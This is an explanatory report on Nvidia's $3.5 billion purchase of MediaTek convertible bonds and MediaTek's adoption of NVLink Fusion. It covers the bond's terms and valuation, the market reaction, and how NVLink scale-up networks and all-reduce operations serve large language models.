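# Nvidia's $3.5 billion investment in MediaTek and MediaTek's adoption of NVLink Fusion

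## What Nvidia and MediaTek announced, and the background

On 31 August 2026, Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip sales, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, announced that they were expanding their partnership, which was already several years old. Nvidia had bought $3.5 billion of MediaTek's convertible bonds, loans that the lender may later exchange for shares. MediaTek would offer its customers NVLink Fusion, a set of Nvidia parts and designs that allows another company's AI chip to be used in an Nvidia machine. The two companies would also keep developing chips for personal computers and cars.

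In the joint press release, NVIDIA (2026) divided the work into three areas. Under "AI infrastructure", MediaTek will use NVLink Fusion to help cloud companies and AI developers design their own chips that fit into Nvidia's data-center racks. Under "Local AI computing", which covers personal computers and workstations, the companies will develop several more generations of the RTX Spark and DGX Spark chips. These pair an Nvidia graphics processor with a MediaTek system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that combines processor cores, memory control and other functions. The automotive work focuses on Dimensity Auto, a line of MediaTek chips that run the displays in a car's cockpit and include Nvidia graphics. The PC and automotive plans mostly continue existing work, while the data-center work adds something new for MediaTek.

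Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the partnership would give customers "the freedom to create differentiated AI systems at enormous scale". Rick Tsai, MediaTek's chief executive, said Nvidia's investment strengthened the collaboration and referred to MediaTek's "leadership position in custom silicon". That description was generous for AI accelerators, because MediaTek began shipping its first one only in September, according to Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026). Huang has since left Nvidia. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (Lilly, 2026) reported his resignation on 12 November, with the finance chief, Colette Kress, taking over as interim chief executive.

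Only the bond purchase was complete on the day of the announcement, and everything else was a promise about future products and customers. Nvidia bought $3.5 billion of an overseas bond issue that totaled $3.9 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, also took part, as Reuters noted, although Google designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. Rooprai (2026), in *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds*, called the deal the latest case of Nvidia helping to finance businesses that build around its technology, a practice that has begun to worry some investors.

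### The two companies

Nvidia became known for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw the images in video games. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which training and running AI models also require. The company now sells GPUs, the processors that sit beside them, the networks that connect them, the software that runs on them, and complete racks that combine all of these. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the figure of a year before. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or roughly 93 percent.

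Like Nvidia, MediaTek is a "fabless" company, which means it designs chips and pays others, mainly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make them. Most of its chips go into phones, televisions and other consumer devices. *MediaTek expands from smartphones into AI infrastructure* (Peddie and Maher, 2026) reports the company's own figures: revenue of $19.1 billion in 2025, chips in more than two billion devices a year, and the largest share of smartphone SoC shipments since the third quarter of 2020. At the end of October 2026, MediaTek was the second most valuable company on the Taiwan stock exchange, worth about $200 billion.

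Lee reported in *MediaTek plans $5 billion financing for AI data-center chips* that MediaTek's mobile-chip revenue fell 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. A memory-chip shortage had raised handset prices, and Tsai expected global phone shipments to fall about 15 percent for the full year. On the same day, 31 July, MediaTek's board approved a $5 billion financing budget, partly to pay for a move into AI chips for data centers. The bond sale followed a month later.

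Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was more than twenty times MediaTek's $5.16 billion. At those rates, the $3.5 billion investment equals less than three days of Nvidia's revenue and about two months of MediaTek's.

### Why companies commission their own AI chips

Nvidia's largest customers are also trying to need it less. Many of them are hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers, and several have put chips of their own into service or into development:

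- Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is the oldest of the well-known ones, and Google both uses it for its own AI models and rents it out through its cloud.
- Amazon's Trainium is the chip that its cloud arm, AWS, offers for training and running models; IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* names the coming fourth generation, Trainium4, among the chips that will connect through NVLink Fusion.
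- Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) serves Meta's own services, such as the ranking of posts and advertisements.
- OpenAI's Jalapeno shows that the practice has spread from cloud companies to the developers of AI models.

Price is one motive. Nvidia's gross margin in the October quarter was 74.8 percent, so the direct cost of what it sold was about a quarter of what customers paid. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on GPUs has good reason to ask whether it could get the same calculations for less. It would still have to pay engineers, a manufacturer and usually a design firm, so a custom chip saves money only for buyers who will install it in very large numbers.

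A custom chip can also be better suited to its workload. A GPU has to run every customer's software, including programs that nobody has written yet. An operator that knows which models it will run, and in what proportions, can leave out circuits it does not need and use the space and electricity for those it does. But the workload may change in the two or three years before the chip arrives.

Dependence on a single supplier is another concern. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA and Mediatek Ink $3.5B Investment Deal, Accelerate NVLink Fusion Adoption* cites the TPU, MTIA and Jalapeno as signs that large AI operators are preparing to move away from Nvidia, or at least hedging against dependence on it. On that reading, Nvidia is hedging too. If some customers are going to build their own chips regardless, it would rather those chips use Nvidia's racks and links than a competitor's.

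In the chip industry, an XPU is an AI accelerator other than an Nvidia GPU, usually one that a large customer designs or has others design for it. "Custom chip" and "ASIC" (application-specific integrated circuit) are broader terms for any chip that serves one customer or one task and is not sold on the open market.

Most companies that want an XPU can't take one from idea to working product alone, so they hire a design partner. *NVIDIA’s $3.5B MediaTek Deal Supercharges NVLink Fusion For Custom AI Chips* (Lilly, 2026) describes MediaTek as taking up this role for cloud providers and model developers. Its best-known competitors are Broadcom and Marvell, both American. The customer typically decides how the chip should calculate. The design partner works out where the circuits go on the silicon, sends the finished design to the factory (the "tape-out"), and gets the first samples to run. How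 much more it does varies. Peddie and Maher distinguish MediaTek's NVLink Fusion route, in which the customer develops a specialized XPU and uses ready-made connections to Nvidia's racks, from a full custom design, in which MediaTek is responsible for the whole accelerator.

### What a custom chip needs around it

Some AI systems fill a steel cabinet taller than a person, with shallow trays stacked in it like drawers. Each tray holds a few AI accelerators and the ordinary central processors (CPUs) that prepare and organize their data. Very fast links connect every tray to a set of switches in the same cabinet, so any accelerator can exchange data with any other almost as though they were parts of one chip. These links are called the scale-up network. A large AI model does not fit on one accelerator, so the operator uses the scale-up network to spread it over dozens.

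More cables connect the cabinet to hundreds or thousands of others across the hall. They form the scale-out network, which usually uses Ethernet or a similar technology called InfiniBand. It is slower than the scale-up network but reaches much further. A scale-up network can also extend beyond one cabinet to a few neighboring ones. NVLink is Nvidia's own scale-up network, and NVLink Fusion lets chips that Nvidia did not design connect to it.

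The XPU's computing circuits are a small part of what has to be built. An accelerator fetches data constantly, so it needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. A factory with spare capacity has to mount the memory and chips in one package, with thousands of tiny connections between them. The package also needs circuits that send signals out at high speed and a network to carry them. The whole system must then run for years in a rack that can power and cool it. In the press release, Nvidia describes this as a long process of engineering, testing and supply-chain work that begins only after a customer has its accelerator design. It proposes that customers leave this work to Nvidia and MediaTek and concentrate on what makes their chip different.

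The companies making this argument sell the solution, but the difficulty is real. Not every customer needs Nvidia's help with it. Google, for example, has for years connected its TPUs through its own scale-up network. The offer should appeal most to companies that want an XPU but have never built the systems needed to support one.

Customers can hire MediaTek without committing to Nvidia's network. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* that MediaTek's clients choose from a catalog of networking technologies, some for links within a rack and some for links between racks. NVLink Fusion adds another option to that catalog.

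### From a car chip to the 2026 deal

The partnership began with cars, as Tsai recalled in 2025, and moved on to small computers. MediaTek helped design GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, a compact workstation for AI developers that Nvidia launched in 2025. The RTX Spark, a related processor for Windows laptops and desktops, followed in June 2026.

The data-center side dates from 18 May 2025, when NVIDIA (2025) introduced NVLink Fusion at the Computex trade show in Taipei. MediaTek was one of the first six companies to adopt it, along with Marvell, Alchip, Astera Labs, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia said the six companies' design services and products for NVLink Fusion were available immediately. So when Nvidia and MediaTek announced fifteen months later that MediaTek "will adopt" the platform, at least part of that adoption had already happened.

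The second announcement, in 2026, added the $3.5 billion investment; Nvidia had reported no investment in MediaTek in 2025. It also expanded the technical package. Nvidia now listed a short-range link for joining an XPU to nearby processors, a small ready-made chip that connects an XPU to NVLink, and NVHBM, a customized form of HBM that it had introduced only the week before. It presented them as a single foundation, built and tested in advance, that would keep pace with its future hardware. In 2025 it had said much less about what a customer would receive.

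According to ServeTheHome, the main change is who sells these technologies. Nvidia had been offering them directly to chip designers, and MediaTek can now offer the complete set to its own clients. The article concludes that the deal contains no significant technology that Nvidia had not already unveiled. That seems fair for the data-center part of the deal, which combines a large investment with a wider sales channel for existing products.

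MediaTek shares that channel with Marvell. On 31 March 2026, Marvell (2026) announced a similar partnership with Nvidia, under which it will provide custom XPUs and networking that works with NVLink Fusion, and Nvidia invested $2 billion in the company. A customer who wants an XPU in an Nvidia rack can therefore seek competing offers from at least two design partners.

### What the companies left out

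In their press release, Nvidia and MediaTek named no customer for the new arrangement and gave no product date or sales target. A month earlier, Tsai had set out MediaTek's target for custom AI chips in general, which was 15 to 20 percent of a market the company expects to reach $80 billion in 2027. By the end of July, MediaTek had finished developing the accelerator that began shipping in September, so it did not result from the August announcement.

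MediaTek was already working on its second AI accelerator before the deal, and Tsai expects high-volume production in the first quarter of 2028. A chip that a customer starts now on the NVLink Fusion platform would probably reach that stage later, unless the ready-made parts shorten the work substantially.

MediaTek stated in a notice attached to the press release that the text describes only the nature and context of the collaboration and is not a forecast of revenue or earnings under Taiwanese law. The risks it listed included slow acceptance by customers and a lack of manufacturing capacity. Nvidia added its usual warning about forward-looking statements. Its list of risks was somewhat longer than at the launch of NVLink Fusion in 2025 and now included the chance that Nvidia will fail to realize the benefits of its investments in other businesses.

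## The convertible bond: terms, value and share-price reaction

Nvidia's potential gain or loss on MediaTek depends on the terms of the convertible bonds. They run for five years and pay no interest, and on 31 August 2026 MediaTek set the price at which Nvidia may exchange them for shares. Nvidia can convert at that price if the shares do well, or wait for repayment if they do badly.

### How a convertible bond works

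An ordinary corporate bond is a loan from investors to a company. The company usually pays interest, called the coupon, and repays the amount it borrowed, the principal, on a fixed date called the maturity. A convertible bond also lets its holder exchange it for a set number of shares instead of being repaid the principal.

Suppose the holder of a $1,000 bond may exchange it for ten shares. The conversion price is then $100 a share. If the shares trade at $80 when the bond matures, ten of them are worth $800, so the holder takes the $1,000 repayment. If they trade at $150, the holder converts the bond into shares worth $1,500.

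Investors pay for this right by accepting less interest than they would get on an ordinary loan. The company therefore borrows more cheaply, according to *The State of the Convertible Bond Market* (Fleisher, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. It also issues fewer shares than it would by selling them directly, because the conversion price normally starts 25 to 30 percent above the market price. The memorandum puts the convertible market at about $300 billion and attributes roughly a fifth of the bonds issued in 2025 to businesses linked to AI, such as data centers and power.

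### What Nvidia bought

Nvidia bought 17,500 units for $3.5 billion, or $200,000 each, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight* (2026). Its purchase made up just under 90 percent of the $3.9 billion issue. The bonds have a zero coupon. MediaTek calls the issue the largest overseas convertible ever sold in Taiwan's capital market, as Liu (2026) reported in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. The Singaporean shipping company BW LPG raised $300 million through convertible bonds in the same few days, and Cheng (2026), in *MediaTek and BW LPG tap convertibles*, treats the two issues as a sign of continuing demand for convertibles in Asia.

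NVIDIA wrote on 31 August that it "has also invested" the $3.5 billion, but MediaTek only set the price that day. It scheduled the issue and the Singapore Exchange listing for 8 September. The bonds mature on 8 September 2031, and holders may convert at any time from three months after issue until then, according to 황 (2026), in *엔비디아-미디어텍 35억달러 동맹 ② '신의 한 수' 두 배 랠리 예고*. That window is longer than in the American deals that Fleisher and colleagues describe, where holders can generally convert only in the last few months, or earlier after certain events, such as a steep rise in the share price.

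The conversion price is NT$4,513.75. 林 (2026), in *輝達砸千億認購海外可轉債！聯發科開盤股價一字鎖漲停*, reported that MediaTek's stock-exchange filing defined it as 115 percent of the 31 August closing share price of NT$3,925. The filing also describes the bonds as unsecured, so MediaTek has pledged no particular assets against them. The 15 percent premium is low by the standard Fleisher and colleagues give. A low premium favors the lender because the share price has to rise less before conversion becomes profitable. In exchange, Nvidia forgoes interest.

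Converting a dollar bond into shares priced in Taiwan dollars also requires an exchange rate. 黃 (2026), in *輝達豪撒千億力挺、聯發科開盤即漲停鎖死！ 黃仁勳這次看上什麼？*, valued Nvidia's $3.5 billion at about NT$110.6 billion, or NT$31.6 to the dollar, and the calculations below use that rate. Issuers usually fix the rate in the bond's terms, so that currency movements don't change the number of shares per unit. With a fixed rate, Nvidia would also gain if the Taiwan dollar strengthened. At NT$30 to the US dollar, the same shares at the same local price would be worth about 5 percent more in US dollars.

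The amount repaid can also depend on the exchange rate. WT Microelectronics, a Taiwanese chip distributor, sold a zero-coupon convertible that it describes as linked to the Taiwan dollar and settled in US dollars. Under those terms, the lender gets back fewer US dollars if the Taiwan dollar has weakened. The figures below assume that MediaTek repays the same number of US dollars it borrowed.

A bondholder is a creditor and has no vote at shareholders' meetings. According to Fleisher and colleagues, investors who negotiate a convertible privately tend to get board seats, vetoes over mergers and votes as though they had already converted, and sometimes accept limits on when they may sell. Neither TrendForce nor KGI's *雙贏合作* (2026), a broker's note published the day after the announcement, lists any such right or restriction among the terms. MediaTek also sold the same bonds to other investors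 and arranged to list them, so the deal looks more like a standard market issue than a privately negotiated one.

Conversion would not give Nvidia much influence over MediaTek either. KGI counts 1,605 million MediaTek shares. If every holder converted, MediaTek would have to issue about 27.3 million more, or 1.67 percent of the enlarged total, which is the maximum dilution that TrendForce reports. Nvidia would receive about 24.5 million of the new shares, which is roughly 1.5 percent of the company and less than four days of average trading in MediaTek's stock.

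### What the bond could be worth

At NT$31.6 to the dollar, each $200,000 unit is worth NT$6.32 million, which converts into about 1,400 shares at NT$4,513.75 each. For all 17,500 units, that makes the 24.5 million shares. The table compares what Nvidia would have in September 2031 at different share prices with what it would have if it had spent the same $3.5 billion on MediaTek shares at NT$3,925. The comparison uses a constant exchange rate and excludes dividends.

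| MediaTek share price at maturity | Nvidia's convertible bond | The same sum in shares |
|---|---|---|
| NT$1,962.50 (half the August price) | $3.50 billion | $1.75 billion |
| NT$3,925 (unchanged) | $3.50 billion | $3.50 billion |
| NT$4,513.75 (the conversion price) | $3.50 billion | $4.03 billion |
| NT$5,492 | $4.26 billion | $4.90 billion |
| NT$6,600 (KGI's twelve-month target) | $5.12 billion | $5.89 billion |
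| NT$7,850 (double the August price) | $6.09 billion | $7.00 billion |

If MediaTek's shares double, Nvidia makes about $2.6 billion, some $0.9 billion less than if it had bought the shares outright. If they halve, Nvidia loses only the interest it could have earned elsewhere, while a shareholder would have lost half the investment. Doubling is plausible, since the shares rose 217 percent in the twelve months to 1 September, and they could presumably fall just as fast.

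Nvidia gives up interest by holding the bond. Invested at 4 percent a year, $3.5 billion would earn $140 million in the first year and grow to $4.26 billion by September 2031. For the bond to match that, MediaTek's shares would have to reach about NT$5,492, or 40 percent above the August price.

Discounted at the same illustrative rate of 4 percent a year, a promise to pay $3.5 billion in five years is worth about $2.88 billion today. Nvidia paid $3.5 billion, so the other $0.62 billion bought the right to convert, along with whatever the alliance with MediaTek is worth. That difference would be $0.48 billion at 3 percent and $0.76 billion at 5 percent.

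The Black-Scholes formula is the usual way to estimate whether $0.62 billion was a high price for the option. It values an option from the current share price, the conversion price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility, which measures how widely the share price swings in a year. With the figures above and a volatility of 20 percent, the formula gives about $0.6 billion, close to what Nvidia paid. With 40 percent, it gives $1.1 billion. An option on a more volatile share is worth more because its owner profits from large rises but can choose not to exercise it after large falls.

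For MediaTek, a volatility of 40 percent is more believable than 20 percent. A volatility of 20 percent implies typical daily moves of a little over 1 percent, but MediaTek's shares rose 9.9 percent on 31 July. Over the preceding year they traded between NT$1,145 and NT$4,640. The high was above Nvidia's conversion price, so conversion could become profitable without the shares reaching a new high.

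On this estimate, Nvidia got the option for less than it was worth and paid nothing extra for the alliance. The estimate is rough and could be too high. A holding this large is hard to sell at full value, and MediaTek might have the right to redeem the bonds early. Many issuers can do so once their shares have stayed above about 130 percent of the conversion price, which here would be around NT$5,870. Nvidia would then have to convert sooner than it might like, keeping any further rise in the shares but losing the promise of repayment. Still, other investors bought the same bonds without an Nvidia-style partnership, which suggests the terms were attractive on their own.

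### Why MediaTek borrowed

The bond followed July's $5 billion financing budget. According to Lee, Tsai described the budget as a flexible framework that gave the company "optionality, when needed". KGI calls the $5 billion capital spending, or money for buildings and equipment, but Tsai described permission to raise funds. If the bond counts towards that limit, MediaTek can raise about $1.1 billion more.

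At the end of 2025, MediaTek held NT$224 billion more in cash and short-term investments than it owed lenders, or about $7.1 billion at NT$31.6 to the dollar. The risk of default was therefore low, which helps explain why MediaTek could borrow without collateral.

KGI expects MediaTek to spend the money mainly on securing supplies, especially IC substrates, the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the circuit board beneath it. A design partner that takes on large orders has to pay for parts and manufacturing months before its customer pays for finished chips. KGI forecasts that MediaTek's inventories will rise from NT$67 billion to NT$145 billion in 2026 and reach NT$487 billion in 2028 as it makes AI chips for Google in volume. The broker expects free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, to fall from NT$67 billion in 2025 to negative NT$20 billion in 2026.

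MediaTek could have found much of the money by cutting its dividend payments, which KGI estimates at about NT$86 billion for 2026, or 70 percent of what the bond raised. Borrowing at no interest let it keep the dividend and build up inventory. If it had sold $3.9 billion of new shares at NT$3,925, it would have issued about 31.4 million immediately. The bond will require at most 27.3 million on the initial terms, and none if the share price stays low. In that case, MediaTek must repay $3.9 billion in 2031, probably after its AI business has disappointed.

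Selling nine-tenths of the issue to Nvidia probably also reduced the pressure from short selling that an issue of this size would normally put on MediaTek's shares. Some funds that buy convertibles protect themselves by selling the company's shares short, borrowing them and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Fleisher and colleagues note that convertibles generally increase short selling of the issuer's shares. A strategic partner has much less reason to sell short than a hedge fund.

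### Alphabet's smaller purchase

Alphabet did not disclose how much of the issue it bought, but it must have bought less than $400 million, because Nvidia took all but $400 million and Alphabet shared the remainder with international institutions. Even the full $400 million would convert into only 2.8 million shares, or less than 0.2 percent of MediaTek.

Amin Vahdat, Google's senior vice president for AI and infrastructure, described the purchase as an opportunity to invest in an excellent company, according to 台灣大紀元's *認購聯發科可轉債 Google副總裁：投資優秀公司機會*. As a MediaTek customer, Google also has a more specific interest in the company being well funded, because MediaTek is about to buy large quantities of parts on Google's behalf.

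Google's arrangement with Marvell, another of its design partners, explicitly ties equity to sales. Marvell disclosed in August that it had granted Google warrants, or rights to buy shares from the company, over as many as 58.97 million shares. TrendForce reports that most of them become available in 240 steps, each tied to $500 million of revenue from custom products, so Google would have to account for $120 billion of revenue to complete every step. The published terms of MediaTek's bond contain no such link, so Alphabet and Nvidia can convert whether or not anyone orders chips.

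### How investors reacted

The Taiwan Stock Exchange does not let a share's price move more than 10 percent in a day. On 1 September MediaTek opened at that limit, up NT$390 at NT$4,315, and closed there. *快訊／聯發科「富爸爸」輝達千億加持 漲停委買逾2.6萬張* (高, 2026) reported that twenty minutes into trading, buy orders for 26,903 lots of 1,000 shares were unfilled, about four times an average day's trading.

The rise added about NT$626 billion, or nearly $20 billion, to MediaTek's market value, more than five times what Nvidia invested. The cash alone cannot explain this, because it came with an equal debt, and the value of borrowing without interest is far too small. Investors must have been paying for what they thought the deal would bring, whether orders for custom chips, more PC and car business, or simply Nvidia's endorsement. TrendForce and 黃 both describe the purchase as Nvidia's first investment in a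 company listed in Taiwan, which probably strengthened the effect of the endorsement.

Investors also bought shares in other Taiwanese chip companies. The Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, closed at its highest level in two months, and dealers credited the Nvidia investment, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex soars to 2-month closing high on Nvidia-MediaTek deal* (2026). Even after the jump, MediaTek's shares were 5.3 percent lower than three months earlier.

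Nvidia's own share price on 31 August is weak evidence of how investors viewed the deal. American markets fell that morning, which the Taiwanese news site ETtoday attributed to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, rising bond yields and expectations of higher interest rates. During trading, the Dow Jones index was down 0.66 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 0.45 percent. The effect of an investment equal to less than three days of Nvidia's revenue would be hard to detect on such a day.

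KGI welcomed the deal as good for both companies. Its analysts argued that Nvidia might earn a high return on the bond even as a purely financial investment, and that Nvidia's involvement would diversify MediaTek's AI business. Yet they left their twelve-month target for the shares at NT$6,600, where they had set it on 31 July, even though MediaTek's market value had just risen by nearly $20 billion on the news.

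That target depends on profits that are still two years away. KGI multiplied its 2028 earnings forecast of NT$264 a share by 25, a ratio it describes as typical of a cyclical peak. MediaTek earned NT$66 a share in 2025, so to justify the target, the company has to quadruple its earnings and investors have to keep paying a peak multiple. Opinion about MediaTek has changed quickly. KGI's target was only NT$1,300 in October 2025. The risks KGI names are falling smartphone shipments and slower progress in AI chips.

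### The shares since September, and Nvidia's accounts

At NT$4,315, MediaTek's shares needed to rise another 4.6 percent to reach the conversion price. They seem to have moved further below it by the end of October, when MediaTek's market value of about $200 billion worked out at roughly $125 a share. The conversion price is equivalent to about $143 at NT$31.6 to the dollar, so the shares would have been some 13 percent below the level at which Nvidia could profit from converting.

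Nvidia could not have converted the bond by early December 2026, because conversion was not allowed until three months after the issue date, on 8 December. The start of the conversion period should matter little. A holder who converts when the shares trade below the conversion price gives up a claim worth $3.5 billion at maturity for shares worth less. Even above that price, waiting is usually better, because the bond's value already rises with the shares and the holder keeps the right to repayment. The main reason to convert early is to receive dividends, which bondholders don't get, but many convertibles remove that reason by lowering the conversion price when the company pays a dividend.

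In the meantime the bond can still affect Nvidia's profits. Nvidia first held it in the quarter that ended on 25 October. American accounting rules generally require the holder of a bond convertible into easily traded shares to report changes in the value of either the conversion right or the whole bond as profit or loss. When MediaTek's shares move, Nvidia therefore has a gain or loss to report even if it has sold nothing. The amounts are small relative to Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. At an assumed volatility of 40 percent, a rise in the shares like the one on 1 September would add about $0.2 billion to the value of the conversion right.

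## How NVLink makes a rack of chips work as one machine

Besides giving Nvidia a claim on MediaTek through the bond, the deal gives MediaTek's customers access to NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network. NVLink's value to them depends on how often the chips running a large model have to exchange data and how long they wait for that data.

### Why chips have to share a model

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the chips that run it must hold all of them in memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which occupy 810 GB at two bytes each. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with a fifth of the memory kept free for other purposes, the model needs at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB each, or six of the newer B200s. By the same method, the open model Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion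 parameters, would need 39 B200s, or 20 if each parameter took only one byte.

Splitting a model also makes it faster. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), the chips have to read the parameters they use from memory. Eight chips that each hold an eighth of the parameters can read them in about an eighth of the time one chip would take.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, among chips. This arithmetic is mostly multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the products. For example, if one output is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5, one chip computes 6, another computes 20, and they must add these partial results to get 26. A real layer has thousands of outputs for every token, and all the chips need the totals before they can go on. An operation called an all-reduce adds up the partial results and gives every chip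 the totals. Xu and colleagues assume two all-reduces per layer, so Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, would need 252 for each token it generates.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain separate blocks of parameters called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to return. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one chip has 512 tokens whose experts are all on other chips. It sends 58.7 MB and receives about as much back. To finish both transfers in 0.5 to 1 millisecond, it needs a bandwidth of 117 to 235 GB/s. Traffic can also be uneven, because a chip with a popular expert receives more tokens than the others.

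### How long an all-reduce takes

One common method arranges the chips in a ring. Each chip cuts its data into as many pieces as there are chips and passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the piece on. Eventually each chip holds one finished piece. The chips then send the finished pieces around the ring until all of them have the complete result. The time this takes is

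t = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B

where t is the time in seconds, N is the number of chips, S is the amount of data each chip starts with, in bytes, and B is the rate at which each chip can send, in bytes per second. Each half of the process takes N − 1 rounds, and a chip sends S/N bytes in every round.

For 64 MB shared by eight chips, 2(N − 1)/N is 1.75, so each chip sends 112 MB. This takes about 0.12 milliseconds at 900 GB/s each way, the speed of NVLink on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. An 800-gigabit network port carries 100 GB/s each way and would take about 1.1 milliseconds. In Llama 3.1 405B, 64 MB is the data for slightly under 2,000 tokens. Reading a prompt of that length requires 252 such exchanges, taking about 0.03 seconds in total over NVLink and 0.28 seconds over the network port.

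The formula covers only the time data spends moving at full speed. Every round also has a fixed delay, or latency, however little data it carries. When the model generates one token at a time, each chip has only about 33 KB to share, and the formula gives 0.06 microseconds over NVLink and 0.6 over the port. If each of the ring's 14 rounds had a latency of one microsecond, the total delay would be 14 microseconds, and the difference in bandwidth would hardly matter. Xu and colleagues estimate that a service generating a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds has only 4 to 10 microseconds for each all-reduce, if all-reduces take up a tenth of the time. A ring would be too slow, so software needs a method with fewer rounds.

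Real links also fall short of their rated speed. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) measured 64 percent of the rated speed on Nvidia's H200 GPUs. At that rate, a 0.12-millisecond transfer would take 0.19 milliseconds. A transfer adds no time if the chips have other calculations to do in the meantime. They often do when fetching parameters for a later layer, but in tensor parallelism the next step usually needs the result of the all-reduce.

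### From the chip to the rack

Inside a chip, data moves along many wires side by side. That many wires won't fit between chips, so circuits called SerDes (serializer/deserializer) combine the data into a few very fast streams, and matching circuits at the other end split it up again. An NVLink is a bundle of wire pairs with a SerDes driving each pair, as Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* explains. The two wires in a pair carry opposite signals, and the receiver reads the difference between them, which cancels much of the interference.

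Linking every chip directly to every other chip is practical only in small groups. With 72 chips, each would need 71 links and could use only one of them to reach any given chip. Even Nvidia's DGX-1, an early server with eight GPUs, linked only some of the pairs directly. The other pairs communicated over PCIe, the slower standard connection inside computers.

Switches solve both problems. In the Blackwell rack that Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025) describes, each of the 72 GPUs has 18 links, one to each of 18 switch chips. Data sent from one GPU to another passes through a single switch chip, and a GPU can use all 18 links at once to send to one other GPU. The GPUs sit in 18 trays of four and the switch chips in nine trays of two. Copper cables at the back of the rack, which Nvidia calls the spine, connect the trays. In the newer Rubin rack, the spine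 has 5,000 cables and each switch tray holds four switch chips, according to Nvidia.

NVLink also lets a chip read and write another chip's memory directly. On a scale-out network, software normally has to hand the data to a network adapter, which sends it to the other machine. Over NVLink, a program can use an ordinary load or store instruction with an address in another chip's memory. This removes several steps from small transfers, where latency matters most. The other chip's memory is still much slower to reach than the chip's own, so programmers have to decide carefully which chip holds which data.

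The switches can also do some of the arithmetic. Nvidia calls this SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). In an all-reduce, the switch collects the partial results, adds them and sends the total to all the chips. Each chip sends its data roughly once, whereas in a large ring it would send almost twice as much. This also avoids the ring's long series of rounds. Nvidia lists 130 TB/s for ordinary exchanges across the Blackwell rack and 260 TB/s for all-reduces, which is consistent with halving the traffic.

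### The NVLink generations

The table shows NVIDIA's published figures for the last three generations. The headline bandwidth adds both directions, so B in the all-reduce formula is half that figure.

| | NVLink 4 | NVLink 5 | NVLink 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU generation | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
| Links per GPU | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Bandwidth per GPU, both directions | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s |
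| Bandwidth per GPU, each direction | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| GPUs in one group | 8 | 8 or 72 | 8 or 72 |
| Total bandwidth of the largest group | 7.2 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s |

NVLink 5 doubled the speed of each link, and NVLink 6 doubled the number of links. The group of linked GPUs grew from eight to 72 with Blackwell and has not grown since. NVIDIA says the current rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production.

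Nvidia's August 2025 roadmap listed NVLink 7 at 5.4 TB/s, 50% more than NVLink 6. As of March 2026, the company planned to introduce it in 2027 with Kyber, a new rack design that holds 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) reports that NVLink 7 will also appear in a GPU for scientific simulation, which Nvidia announced in November 2026 and expects by 2028. Nvidia's longer-term plans extend to groups of 1,152 GPUs.

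Nvidia's product names are a poor guide to a system's size. In March 2025, "NVL576" meant a single Kyber rack, named for the 576 separate pieces of silicon in its GPUs. A year later, Nvidia used the same name for eight connected racks with 72 GPUs each.

### What larger groups have gained

Nvidia has published the largest gains, reporting that NVLink delivers up to 2.3 times the token output of "leading off-the-shelf" Ethernet on mixture-of-experts models. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 235B and simulated a model with two trillion parameters, but it does not name the Ethernet equipment. Nvidia also cites a fiftyfold improvement in performance per watt on mixture-of-experts models from Hopper to Blackwell. That comparison does not isolate NVLink's effect, because Nvidia changed the GPU, link speed, group size and software at the same time.

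Independent research supports the idea that communication between chips holds large models back. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) ran three DeepSeek models on eight H200 GPUs. The largest, with 671 billion parameters, used only about 50 to 60 percent of the available memory bandwidth on average, which the paper attributes to time spent synchronizing the chips and routing tokens to experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that latency within and between servers limits speed more than memory bandwidth does when many chips serve a model together. Neither paper shows how much a group of 72 chips gains over a group of eight.

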